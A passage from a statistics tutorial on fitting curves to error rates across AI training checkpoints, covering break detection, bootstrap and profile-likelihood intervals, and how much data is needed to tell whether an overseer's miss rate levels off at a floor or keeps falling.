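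The Davies test corrects for this in segmented regression. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) uses it to check a suspected bend in the relation between the brightness of pulsating stars and their period. The test computes a standardised statistic at each candidate break. If M is the largest absolute value and V is the total up-and-down movement of the statistic across the candidates, the two-sided p-value is at most about

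2·[Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2)/√(8π)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With M = 2.5, an analyst who ignored the search would report p = 0.012. If V = 3, the corrected value is 0.065, and the break no longer passes.

A separate problem is that results from neighbouring checkpoints are correlated. These checkpoints share most of what the model has learned, and analysts often test them on the same items, so a lucky result at one tends to recur at the next. *Changepoint Detection* (2021), an analysis of the same English temperature record, notes that correlation and real shifts both produce long runs above or below the average. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and fades geometrically with distance, the variance of the average over a long stretch is three times what it would be if the results were independent. A test that assumes independence then gives a false alarm about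 26% of the time instead of 5% when comparing two such stretches, even if the analyst chose the dividing point in advance.

Simulation can deal with the search, the correlation and the smooth decline together.

1. Fit the best smooth curve without a break, and estimate how strongly neighbouring residuals are correlated.
2. Generate a thousand or more artificial trajectories from that curve, with the same sample sizes and correlation.
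3. Run the whole break search on each, and record how much the best break improves on the smooth curve.
4. Accept the real break only if its improvement exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

The correlation in the first step may be overestimated. Fang and Siegmund found that a real break can make correlation look much stronger than it is, which hides the break. An analyst can guard against this by repeating the simulation with the correlation left over after fitting the suspected break. If the two versions disagree, there are too few data to tell whether the break is real. Ten checkpoints from one run give only a rough estimate of correlation, and a repeat run with a different random seed would be better evidence than any correction.

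### Broken neural scaling laws

Straight segments are a crude description of a curve that bends gradually. Caballero and colleagues join power laws instead. With c as the floor, a as the amplitude and b as the first decay exponent, their formula is

u(x) = c + a·x^(−b) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−Δᵢ·fᵢ).

Each factor in the product adds one break. Break i lies at dᵢ, changes the exponent by Δᵢ, and is sharper when fᵢ is smaller. The factor is nearly 1 when x is far below dᵢ and close to (x/dᵢ)^(−Δᵢ) when x is far above it, so the exponent becomes b + Δ₁ after the first break. If the exponent turns negative, the curve rises, so the formula can describe a trajectory that falls, rises and falls again.

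Caballero and colleagues claim that their formula both fits and extrapolates well. They fitted the smaller-scale points of each curve and predicted the rest. Their formula gave the best forecast on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks in a public benchmark. The next best formula did so on 14% and 10%.

A later comparison was less favourable. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, tested it against several rivals while developing their own forecasting method. Lower values in the table are better, and 0.1 means forecasts were typically off by about 10%.

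| Formula | Image tasks | Language tasks | Language-model training curves | Curves that fall, rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, no floor | 0.105 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.114 |
| Power law with a floor | 0.082 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.114 |
| Flat start, then power law with a floor | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| Broken power law | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.100 | 0.047 |

The broken power law was clearly best on the curves that change direction, and slightly ahead on the first two sets. On 192 training curves from language models, it was the worst of the five formulas tested, behind even the power law without a floor. A formula with one break has six parameters, and on a curve that doesn't need them, the extra parameters can fit a bend to noise. Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding back the last few points. This limits the overfitting, but it leaves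 the points that matter most for a forecast out of the fit. These are all curves of loss or task performance, so it isn't yet known how well the formula would fit undetected errors.

Even where the formula extrapolates well, it has to be fitted to points that reach the break. On four-digit addition, it predicted the rest of the curve only when the fitted points reached at least 720 training examples, well past the break at about 415. To test whether noise was the cause, Caballero and colleagues repeated the fit on noiseless data generated from their fitted formula. They still needed points up to about 415.

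The formula shows why. At half the distance to a sharp break with f = 0.1 that will add 2 to the exponent, the break's factor is (1 + 0.5¹⁰)^(−0.2), or 0.9998, so it has lowered the part of the error rate above the floor by 0.02%. No realistic audit could detect that change, and the measurements would be practically the same if the break were twice as far away or absent. A gradual break gives more warning because its factor departs from 1 much earlier.

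A flat stretch is therefore ambiguous even with a formula that allows for breaks. Lee and colleagues point out that the curve may have nearly reached its floor or may not have begun its main descent. They trained their method on artificial curves with random breaks, but when the visible part of a curve ended in a decline, they never had the method predict another break. They reasoned that almost anything could happen next, and that allowing for all of it would make the forecasts too vague to be accurate.

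## Putting an uncertainty range on the floor

In the first curve-fitting example, a system made 120, 70, 45, 33 and 26 undetected errors per 1,000 outputs at five checkpoints, and the best-fitting floor was 2.0%. A different set of 1,000 test items or a second training run would have given slightly different counts, and therefore a different floor. An uncertainty range shows how much the floor could vary, but it covers only the sources of variation the analyst includes.

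### The bootstrap

Ideally, the analyst would repeat the study a thousand times and see how much the floor varied. The *bootstrap* imitates this with the data from a single study. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) describes it as treating the data as if they were the population. For an audit of 300 outputs that found nine errors, it works as follows.

1. Draw 300 outputs at random from the 300, putting each one back before the next draw. Some outputs will appear twice or more and others not at all.
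2. Calculate the error rate in the new sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times. The spread of the results estimates how much the error rate would vary between real audits.

The middle 95% of the results form a *percentile interval*. Here it runs from about 1.3% to 5.0%, close to the 1.6% to 5.6% that the binomial distribution gave earlier.

The same steps work for a floor, except that the second step is the whole curve fit. Each refit needs the same grid, limits and starting points as the original fit. Refits that stop early give far too narrow a range, as happened with the Chinchilla scaling law.

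### What to redraw

A trajectory contains items, checkpoints and perhaps several training runs, and the analyst can redraw any of them.

| What the analyst redraws | Variation it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The choice of items | Differences between training runs |
| Residuals around the fitted curve | Scatter of single checkpoints, whatever the cause | Correlation between checkpoints; differences between runs |
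| Blocks of neighbouring residuals | The same scatter, with correlation over short stretches | Differences between runs |
| Whole training runs | Seeds and anything else that differs between runs | The choice of items, if all runs share them |
| Simulated counts from the fitted curve | The noise built into the simulation, usually binomial | Everything else |

When the study tested every checkpoint on the same items, each time the analyst resamples, they should draw one list of items and use it at every checkpoint. Suppose 45 of 1,000 items produced undetected errors at one checkpoint and 33 at the next, and all 33 were among the 45. Only 12 items changed, so the standard error of the drop is 0.34 percentage points. Drawing a separate list for each checkpoint would overstate it at 0.87. On a plateau, separate lists understate the uncertainty instead. If the same 2% of items produce undetected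 errors at five checkpoints, the standard error of their average is 0.44 points, the same as at one checkpoint, but separate lists would give 0.20.

To redraw residuals, the analyst keeps the fitted curve, picks residuals at random and adds them back to it. Error counts vary less when the rate is low, so the analyst should use Pearson residuals and rescale them for each checkpoint. This method needs many more checkpoints than parameters. With five checkpoints and three parameters, the fit absorbs so much of the noise that the residuals have, on average, about two fifths of the noise variance. The example is an extreme case because its counts were rounded from an exact curve, so the residuals and the width of the resulting interval are both almost zero.

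Redrawing single residuals also breaks up any run of checkpoints that were all above or all below the curve. A *block bootstrap* keeps such runs together by redrawing several neighbouring residuals at a time. The blocks must be longer than the correlation lasts, but short enough that the data contain many different blocks. Ten checkpoints contain only eight different blocks of three, which is too few for a reliable interval.

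The last option in the table, the *parametric bootstrap*, generates new sets of counts from the fitted curve and refits the curve to each set. It works with very few checkpoints, but the analyst has to choose a noise model. If the real counts are overdispersed, binomial simulation gives ranges that are too narrow.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used this method on models that learned chess from human games and then practised puzzles by reinforcement learning. They estimated a ceiling, the share of puzzles a model would solve on the first attempt with unlimited practice. Subtracting the ceiling from 1 gives a floor on errors, but these are ordinary errors, not undetected ones, because the study had no equivalent of an overseer. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run and took 90% intervals from 500 simulated data sets per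 run. The ceilings of ten runs with 20-million-parameter models ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. The runs started from models with different amounts of pretraining, and those with more pretraining generally had higher ceilings, so this range doesn't measure chance variation.

The researchers left larger models out of this analysis because their runs had not come close to levelling off. They estimated that finding those ceilings would take about ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute per run. The formula shows why. If R₀ is the starting success rate, A the ceiling and x the logarithm of compute, their curve is

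R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + e^(−γ(x − m))),

where m is the midpoint and γ the steepness. Well before the midpoint, this is approximately R₀ + (A − R₀)·e^(γ(x − m)). Doubling A − R₀ and moving m to the right by (ln 2)/γ leaves that expression unchanged, so early data cannot distinguish a high, distant ceiling from a low, near one. A bootstrap of such data would give a very wide range, or one set mainly by the limits on the search.

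### Why one run cannot stand in for another

A *seed* fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. If chance leaves one run with a floor one point above the average for its training recipe, every checkpoint of that run includes the extra point, and so does every resample of those checkpoints. We can therefore use resampling to estimate how precisely we have measured that run's floor, but not how much floors vary between seeds. Estimating that variation requires more runs with different seeds.

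With several runs, all tested on the same items, the analyst can use a two-level bootstrap.

1. Draw as many runs as there are in the study, with replacement.
2. Draw one list of items, also with replacement. Use it for every selected run and every checkpoint.
3. Add up the undetected errors at each checkpoint. A run or item drawn twice counts twice.
4. Refit the curve and record the floor, the exponent and any forecast of interest.
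5. Repeat at least 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the floors. Report how many were exactly zero.

If each run had its own items, the second step should draw them separately for each run. The loop can also draw related items as whole groups and redraw the sensitivity and specificity of the reference labels, as in the studies described earlier.

A bootstrap over only a few runs gives an interval that is too narrow. Suppose five runs have floors of 1.2%, 1.9%, 2.4%, 2.6% and 3.4%, with an average of 2.3%. Redrawing these five values gives a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.9%, while the standard formula for small samples, which uses the *t* distribution, gives 1.3% to 3.3%. With three runs, the bootstrap has only ten different combinations to draw. Both methods give an interval for the recipe's average floor. For an operator who will train and deploy one system, the relevant range is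 the one for the next single run, which is much wider (zero to 4.8% in this example).

Fits can differ even when the seed stays the same. In Ding (2026), *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, 127 people in a graduate course followed the same written protocol. Each trained standard models, such as random forests, on three of 18 data sets and fitted a power law with a floor to the error at seven training-set sizes. This was ordinary prediction error, with no overseer involved. Everyone used the same seed, but for a given model and data set, the standard deviation of the decay exponent across people averaged 14.4% of the mean. The differences came from choices the protocol had left open, such as how to handle missing values.

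The spread varied widely around the average. Of the 71 combinations of model and data set that at least five people had fitted, 13 gave identical exponents and 10 had a spread of 30% or more. Ding considers spreads that large more consistent with programming mistakes than with legitimate choices. He also notes that a study with several seeds would find a larger total spread. In the five-checkpoint example, a 14% change in the exponent corresponds to a change of about half a percentage point in the best-fitting floor.

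### The profile-likelihood interval

A second kind of interval uses the likelihood directly. It contains every floor that fits the data almost as well as the best one when the other parameters are refitted for each floor. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) gives the general theory. The steps for the power law with a floor are as follows.

1. Find the best fit and its log-likelihood, ℓ_max.
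2. Lay out a grid of floors, including exactly zero. At each floor c, hold c fixed and find the a and b with the highest likelihood. The result, ℓ_p(c), is the *profile log-likelihood*.
3. Calculate W(c) = 2·(ℓ_max − ℓ_p(c)).
4. Keep every floor with W(c) of at most 3.84. These form an approximate 95% interval.

The threshold of 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. W follows this distribution in large samples if c is the true floor and is not at the edge of its permitted range. In the example, W is twice the drop in log-likelihood along the ridge described earlier.

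| Floor c | 0% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best exponent b | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.56 |
| W(c) | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

W reaches 3.84 at a floor of about 3.4%, which is the upper end of the interval. At a floor of zero, W is only 2.1, so the interval includes zero. The analyst can report that the floor is probably below 3.4%, but not that it is above zero.

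The interval is lopsided because the curve can fit the data more easily with a low floor than with a high one. The part of the curve above the floor can't be negative, so a floor of 3.5% keeps the whole curve above 3.5%. At the last checkpoint, that curve predicts about 36 errors, compared with 26 in the data. If the floor is zero, a slower decline makes up for most of the missing floor, and the curve predicts about 22 errors.

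Many fitting programs report a standard error instead. In this example it is about 0.9 points, so the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from about 0.2% to 3.8%. That interval misleadingly excludes zero, because a standard error describes the likelihood only near its peak, and the likelihood falls more slowly below the 2% estimate than above it.

Ten times as many outputs at each checkpoint, with the same proportions of errors, would multiply every value of W by ten and narrow the interval to roughly 1.3% to 2.5%. This likelihood assumes that checkpoints are independent and that counts are binomial. If the counts are overdispersed, the analyst can divide W by the overdispersion factor, which widens the interval. If all checkpoints share the same items, or the analyst wants the interval to apply to other seeds, the two-level bootstrap is a better choice.

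### When the true floor may be zero

An undetected-error rate can't be negative, so a floor of zero lies at the edge of the permitted range. If the true floor is zero, a slightly negative floor would fit about half of all data sets best. Because the fit is restricted to non-negative values, the estimate for those data sets is exactly zero, and the estimates pile up there instead of forming a bell curve.

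Ding lists 26 power-law fits with a floor below 0.15, and seven of them have a floor of 0.000. Six of the seven come from data sets with 1,000 rows or fewer. With so little data, a fitted floor of zero is weak evidence that the error would disappear. One of the seven fits has an exponent of 0.038 and would need about 2.8 billion rows to reach an error of 0.15.

*Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (Andrews, 2000) showed that the ordinary bootstrap can fail at this edge. Horowitz illustrates the problem with measurements from a normal distribution that has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean known not to be negative. The best estimate of the mean is the sample average or zero, whichever is larger. If the true mean is zero, the estimate is exactly zero in half of all samples. The bootstrap should reproduce that half, but it redraws from a sample whose average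 is rarely exactly zero. If that average is one standard error above zero, only 16% of the resamples give an estimate of zero, compared with 84% if it is one standard error below. A bigger sample doesn't help, because its average will still typically be about one standard error from zero.

An inaccurate distribution can still give an interval that is wide enough. In this example, a 95% percentile interval misses the true value only when its lower end is above zero, which happens 2.5% of the time, so it covers the true value 97.5% of the time. Andrews (1997), in *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap*, found that two types of percentile interval cover the true value more often than intended. But a floor is harder to estimate than an average, because the amplitude and exponent vary with it, so this result may not hold for a floor.

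One proposed repair is *subsampling*, which draws smaller samples without replacement, such as 250 of 1,000 items. Horowitz notes that it works under weaker conditions than the bootstrap. A related method, the m out of n bootstrap, draws the smaller samples with replacement. Andrews and Han (2009) found in *Invalidity of the bootstrap and the m out of n bootstrap* that this method can also fail for interval endpoints in models defined by inequalities. Neither method is a safe default for a floor near zero.

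To test whether the floor is zero, the likelihood method needs only a different threshold. If the floor is zero, W(0) is exactly zero in the half of data sets where the best-fitting floor would be negative if negative values were allowed. In the other half, it follows the usual chi-squared distribution. Chernoff derived this half-and-half mixture in 1954, and Self and Liang extended the theory in 1987 to true values at the edge of the whole permitted range (Bertinelli Salucci, Kvellestad and De Bin, 2025, *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic*). The chance that W(0) exceeds a given threshold is therefore half the usual one, so a 5% test should use the value that the chi-squared distribution exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.71. With the usual threshold of 3.84, the test would reject a true zero only 2.5% of the time and would miss more real floors.

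In the example, W(0) is 2.1, which gives a p-value of about 7.6% instead of the 15% from the usual rule. Even with the correct threshold, the data do not exclude a floor of zero, although the curve that produced them has a floor of 2%.

The value of 2.71 applies when every other parameter is well inside its range. A beta-binomial fit may violate this condition, because its overdispersion cannot be negative and its true value may be zero. Bertinelli Salucci and colleagues study cases where the parameter of interest and one other parameter are both at the edge of their ranges. If the unrestricted estimates of the two parameters have a correlation of 0.5, the 5% threshold rises to about 3.3, and a test that uses 2.71 gives false alarms about 7% of the time. If the correlation is negative, the half-and-half rule is too cautious. Brazzale and Mameli separately discuss parameters that lose their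 meaning. On a trajectory with no decline, the amplitude a is zero and any exponent fits equally well, so neither threshold is reliable.

### Checking the interval by simulation

These thresholds are approximations for large samples, and few trajectories have many checkpoints or many late errors. The analyst should therefore check *coverage*, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true floor.

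1. Choose a plausible true curve, such as the best fit.
2. Simulate a complete study from it, with the same checkpoints, sample sizes and labelling errors as the real one. Include overdispersion, correlation between checkpoints and variation between runs if the real data have them.
3. Apply the entire procedure to the simulated data, including any choice of fitting window, and record whether the interval contains the floor that generated them.
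4. Repeat 1,000 times. If the true coverage is 95%, the observed figure should usually fall between about 93.6% and 96.4%.
5. Repeat everything with other plausible curves, including the best one with a floor of zero and one with a floor near the upper end of the interval.

Testing several curves matters because coverage can be right when the true floor is 2% and wrong when it is zero. If a profile interval's coverage is too low, the analyst can replace the chi-squared threshold for each candidate floor with the 95th percentile of the simulated values of W at that floor. Checking a bootstrap interval takes longer, because 1,000 simulated studies with 1,000 resamples each require a million fits. This is usually practical for a three-parameter curve, which is quick to fit, and a smaller trial can find serious problems first.

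The same simulations show how often a study of this size would detect a real floor. In the example, the large-sample approximation suggests that a true floor of 2% would push W(0) above 2.71 only about 40% of the time, but almost always with ten times as many outputs. Analysts can do this calculation before collecting the data to check whether the planned audit is large enough.

Every interval described here assumes that the analyst fitted the right family of curves. The bootstrap refits the same formula each time, the profile likelihood compares floors within that formula, and a coverage simulation usually generates data from that formula too. If the formula is wrong, analyzing more outputs can produce a very narrow range around a floor that does not exist.

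## Telling a floor from a slow decline

Suppose an overseer's miss rate follows 0.40·t^(−0.3) exactly, where t is training time in thousands of steps. This curve has no floor. An analyst measures it at t = 2, 17 and 32, gets 32.5%, 17.1% and 14.1%, and fits an exponential with a floor. For three equally spaced measurements y₁, y₂ and y₃, the fitted floor is

c = (y₁y₃ − y₂²) / (y₁ + y₃ − 2y₂),

which comes to 13.4%. The fit goes through all three points, but the true curve passes 13.4% at about t = 38, reaches 10% at t = 100 and is at 5% by t = 1,000.

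The same thing happens with any three equally spaced points on a power law without a floor. Over equal steps, a power law falls by a smaller fraction each time, so y₁y₃ is always larger than y₂². A pure exponential falls by the same fraction each time, so an exponential can fit these points only if its floor is above zero. The fitted floor is also always below the last measurement, so none of the three points rules it out. A power law with a floor, fitted to the same points, gives c = 0.

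More measurements in the same range would help a little. The exponential is furthest from the true value around t = 5, where it gives 27.1% instead of 24.7%. With 300 wrong outputs at that checkpoint, this 2.4-point difference is about one standard error.

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate what share of patients a treatment has cured. They plot the share who have not yet relapsed, and the curve often flattens. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) explains that if some patients relapse very late, the curve can flatten well before it reaches its limit. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging such a plateau by eye can overestimate the cured share. An overseer that rereads the same wrong outputs produces similar data, in which the errors it never catches correspond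 to cured patients.

The medical literature offers two checks. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) recommends looking for fewer events per unit of time near the end of the study, which here means fewer new catches per reading. The 2026 framework subtracts the fitted plateau from the last observed value and treats a positive gap as a sign that the study may have ended too early. The size of that gap depends on which formula is fitted. In the example, the exponential fit gives a gap of only 0.7 points, although the miss rate still has 14.1 points to fall.

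### Two curves that agree over the measured range

Choosing a better family of curves does not remove the difficulty. The table compares the curve above with a power law that has a floor, 0.0552 + 0.3448·t^(−0.4).

| t | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 40.0% | 32.5% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 17.4% | 14.1% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Floor | 40.0% | 31.7% | 25.3% | 20.5% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 7.7% | 5.5% |

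Up to t = 32, the curves stay within 1.1 points of each other. The gap is 2.7 points at t = 1,024 and approaches 5.5 points as t goes to infinity.

Each time t doubles, the miss rate drops by a fixed fraction of its previous drop, about 81% on the curve without a floor and 76% on the curve with one. If r is that fraction, the remaining drops add up to the last drop times r/(1 − r). Without a floor, the last drop is 3.3 points, so the miss rate has 14.1 points left to fall and approaches zero, whereas with a floor the last drop is 2.8 points, which leaves 8.6 points and a limit of 5.5%. The two last drops therefore differ by 0.5 points, but with 1,000 wrong outputs at each checkpoint, the standard error of the last drop is 1.6 points.

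*Skaling* (2026) uses differences like these to fit training loss. Subtracting one loss from another cancels the floor, so the method fits the shape of the decline first and then estimates the floor from what remains. This reduced most of the Chinchilla law's extrapolation errors. But the method cannot add information, so if r = 0.81 and r = 0.76 fit the data almost equally well, the floor remains poorly determined.

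Real training losses are just as ambiguous. On four published data sets, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. For a given target loss, the most and least optimistic of these curves implied computing budgets that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arose because the standard procedure had missed the best fit.

### How many wrong outputs it takes

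An analyst can calculate in advance how much data would reveal the 5.5% floor.

1. Assume that the curve with the floor is true, and write down its miss rate g at each checkpoint.
2. Find the power law without a floor that comes closest to it. A straight line fitted to ln g against ln t will do, with weights g/(1 − g) to reflect the precision of each measurement. Over the six checkpoints up to t = 32, the closest curve is 0.395·t^(−0.306).
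3. Square the gaps between ln g and the line, multiply them by the weights and add them up. Here the total D is 0.00055.
4. Divide 6.18 by D to get the number of wrong outputs needed at each checkpoint. The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 is the threshold for a one-sided 5% test and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the floor. (The square of 1.645 is the 2.71 used earlier for a floor at the edge of its range.)

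The analyst needs about 11,000 wrong outputs per checkpoint. Adding a seventh checkpoint at t = 1,024 raises D to 0.0100 and lowers the requirement to about 620. Using the exact binomial likelihood changes these figures by less than 5%. The table shows the effect of placing the seventh checkpoint elsewhere.

| Position of the extra checkpoint | None | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
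| Wrong outputs needed per checkpoint | 11,000 | 5,000 | 2,600 | 1,500 | 930 | 620 |

Doubling the range cuts the total number of wrong outputs needed across all checkpoints almost in half, from about 67,000 to 35,000. Doubling the number of checkpoints within the old range barely changes that total.

Range therefore matters more than sample size, but on the training axis, reaching t = 1,024 means training for 32 times as long. On the budget axis, where t could be the number of readings, both designs need about 700,000 readings if each checkpoint has its own sample. The longer design needs reference labels for only about 4,300 wrong outputs, compared with 67,000 for the shorter one. Since expert labels usually cost far more than checker readings, the longer design is normally better. The trajectory is also more likely to change course over a longer range, so the analyst should check for breaks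 before fitting one curve to all of it.

Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, applies similar reasoning to power laws that relate the size of a city or an animal to its output. He fits the rival curve's free constants to match the true curve as closely as possible, then measures how distinguishable the two remain. If the cities grow steadily and their deviations from the law are short-lived, the information for telling the curves apart grows in proportion to the number of cities but with the cube of the length of the record, so a record twice as long gives eight times the information.

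The advantage shrinks if the deviations drift. When they follow a random walk, the information grows only in proportion to the length of the record. Incomes in 381 American metropolitan areas drifted this way, and assuming independent noise overstated the precision of the exponent by a factor of six over 51 years. Deviations in a long training run could drift too, so an analyst should check for correlated residuals before relying on the advantage shown in the table.

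Kirkley also warns that no amount of data can separate two exponents if every system has its own amplitude and appears at only one size. Comparing cities with one another gave an income exponent of 1.07, but following each city over time gave 1.01. A chart of miss rates against model size also compares systems if the models come from different developers, so its slope may reflect differences between their training methods.

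It makes sense to space a fixed number of checkpoints by a constant ratio, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Viering and Loog report the same advice for learning curves, where the aim is to save computing time. They also point out that a linear axis can hide small but real gains, and a slow power law drawn on one looks much like a plateau.

### The local slope

On a chart with two logarithmic axes, the steepness of the trajectory at a given point is its *local slope*. For a power law with a floor, u = c + a·t^(−b), differentiation gives a slope of

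−(d ln u / d ln t) = b·a·t^(−b)/u = b(1 − c/u).

The slope is b everywhere if there is no floor, but with a floor c it falls towards zero as u approaches c, and is half of b when u is 2c. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) makes the same point about training loss, where only the excess above the floor has a constant slope.

| t | 1 | 32 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope without a floor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
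| Slope with a 5.5% floor | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The difference is easy to see at t = 1,024 but not at t = 32. An analyst who estimates the slope from the measurements at t = 16 and t = 32, with 1,000 wrong outputs at each, gets a standard error of 0.15, which is larger than the whole decline from 0.34 to 0.24.

Physicists use this diagnostic to tell whether activity in a simulated system dies out or persists. *Absorbing-state phase transitions with extremal dynamics* estimates each slope over an interval that ends at 20 times its starting time, which reduces the noise. *Order-disorder transition in a model with two symmetric absorbing states* (2012) instead multiplies the activity by t^0.45, so that a power-law decay with exponent 0.45 becomes a flat line. The curve bends upwards if activity persists and downwards if it dies out.

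These methods work well in physics because theory often supplies the exponent and simulations are easy to run in large numbers. *Phase transitions in a lattice population model* ran 100,000 simulations of up to a million time steps each. A trajectory from t = 1 to t = 32 barely fits one interval with a ratio of 20, and its exponent is unknown. Splitting the data in two is more practical. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) divides each fitting window at the geometric mean of its end points and fits the halves separately. The later slope was smaller in every experiment, so the paper concludes that a high R² over the whole window does not establish a constant exponent.

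A falling slope does not prove that there is a floor. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) studies how the effort needed to correct a model's faults grows with its size, and proves that if the total is a sum of power laws, its local exponent changes at a rate equal to the variance of the separate exponents. For a declining error rate, the slope therefore falls whenever different kinds of error decline at different rates. If half of the errors start with an exponent of 0.6 and half with 0.2, the slope is 0.40 at t = 1, 0.28 at t = 32 and 0.22 at t = 1,024. By t = 32 it has fallen about as much as the slope of the curve with a floor, but it then approaches 0.2, and the errors keep declining to zero.

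### Moving the fitting window

Another test is to refit the curve on later and later windows. If the formula is right, the estimated floor should stay within its uncertainty range. The table shows the results of fitting an exponential with a floor to noise-free versions of both curves.

| Points in the window | 2, 17, 32 | 4, 34, 64 | 8, 68, 128 | 16, 136, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted floor, no true floor | 13.4% | 10.9% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
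| Fitted floor, true floor of 5.5% | 13.6% | 11.7% | 10.2% | 9.1% |

The estimates fall in both rows, so the drift shows that the exponential is wrong but not that the floor is zero. In the top row, each estimate is 81% of the previous one, and this ratio stays constant indefinitely. In the bottom row, the ratio rises from 86% to 89% and eventually approaches 100%. Fitting a power law with a floor would estimate the floor at 0% in every window of the top row and 5.5% in every window of the bottom row.

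With real data, each window has fewer data points than the whole trajectory and overlaps with its neighbours, so the estimates are noisy and tend to move together. A steady downward drift over several windows is good evidence that the fitted floor is too high. If the estimate does not move but its range is 10 points wide, the test provides very little evidence either way.

### Comparing and averaging models

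The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) scores each curve by how well it fits, with a penalty for its number of parameters K:

AIC = −2ℓ + 2K,

where ℓ is the log-likelihood and lower scores are better. James and Plank (2007), in *On fitting power laws to ecological data*, explain how to turn the scores into *Akaike weights*. Subtract the lowest AIC from each score to get a difference Δ, calculate e^(−Δ/2) for each curve, and divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

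Suppose an analyst has 1,000 wrong outputs at each of the six checkpoints, and the measurements fall exactly on the curve with the 5.5% floor. Including the floor raises 2ℓ by 0.55 but adds 2 to the penalty. The curve without a floor therefore gets an AIC weight of 67%, even though the data came from the curve with the floor. With 11,000 wrong outputs at each checkpoint, the correct curve gets a weight of 88%.

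*Model averaging* combines the forecasts instead of choosing between them. At t = 1,024, the fitted curve without a floor predicts 4.7% and the curve with a floor predicts 7.7%, so the average with these weights is 5.7%. This is a reasonable compromise for a forecast, but averaging the limits is less sensible. Zero and 5.5% average to 1.8%, a floor that neither curve has and that the data do not support. Reporting both limits with their weights is better.

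The weights depend heavily on which data are fitted. James and Plank compared the same two curves, a power law and an exponential, but fitted them to the distribution of sizes of 789 New Zealand farms instead of a trajectory. The power law fit better if they discarded farms below a cut-off of between 250 and 1,810 hectares, and the exponential fit better at any other cut-off. The estimated exponent ranged from 2 to 3.3.

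Which curve fits best can also depend on how long a period the data cover. In *Attention decay in science*, Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2015) fitted exponentials and power laws, both with a plateau, to the yearly citations of scientific papers after their peak. Both curves fitted most papers, and the exponential usually fitted better, but the power law fitted better for a growing share of papers in recent years. Citations take more than 20 years on average to reach the plateau, and the researchers suggest that those of newer papers may not have reached it yet. An analyst with a short trajectory could likewise prefer a curve only because the data end early.

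AIC also compares only the curves on the analyst's list. Suppose the list contains only two exponentials, one with a floor and one without, and the data come from a power law, which declines to zero. AIC will then give nearly all the weight to the exponential with a floor, even though the true curve has none. The list should include at least one curve that declines slowly to zero.

### Testing the procedure on known curves

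Before trusting any of these methods, the analyst can simulate datasets like their own from every rival model and check whether the method identifies which model produced each dataset. The coverage check described earlier uses simulation in the same way to test an interval.

1. Fit each candidate curve to the real data.
2. Generate 1,000 artificial data sets from each fitted curve, with the real checkpoints and sample sizes.
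3. Run the full procedure on every data set without telling it which curve was used.
4. For each true curve, count how often the procedure picks each candidate.

In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested their curve fitting on generated data before studying how the statistical connection between words weakens with distance. One process produced an exponential decline and the other a power-law decline, and the matching formula fitted clearly better each time. Neither formula had a floor, and they used 8 million samples, so their success does not carry over to a small audit.

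The large-sample approximation gives the results such a simulation should produce for the two curves in this section, with a one-sided 5% test for a floor and 1,000 wrong outputs per checkpoint.

| | Finds a floor when it is 5.5% | Finds a floor when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Six checkpoints, up to t = 32 | 18% | 5% |
| The same six plus t = 1,024 | 93% | 5% |

With six checkpoints, the procedure would miss the floor about four times out of five. A procedure that fitted only exponentials with a floor would make the opposite error, reporting a floor above 10% almost every time there was none.

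A simulation must cover the same range as the real data. Nakaishi and colleagues also generated sentences from a simple grammar in which the connection between parts of a sentence provably declines exponentially once they are far enough apart in the sentence's tree structure. At the distances found in the generated sentences, the decline looked like a power law. Simulating much longer sentences would have shown the exponential decline, but would have misled researchers about what they can detect in sentences of ordinary length.

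### Showing that a floor is small

Failing to detect a floor does not show that undetected errors will fall to zero. As the table above shows, if an overseer permanently misses 5.5% of errors, a test with six checkpoints would fail to detect that floor 82% of the time. Smaller studies are more likely to miss a real floor, so a careless analyst would be the most likely to get a reassuring result.

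An analyst can test whether a floor is below a stated tolerance, called an *equivalence margin*, but no finite sample can prove that the floor is exactly zero. The test reverses the usual burden of proof, because the analyst assumes that the floor is at or above the margin unless the data rule that out.

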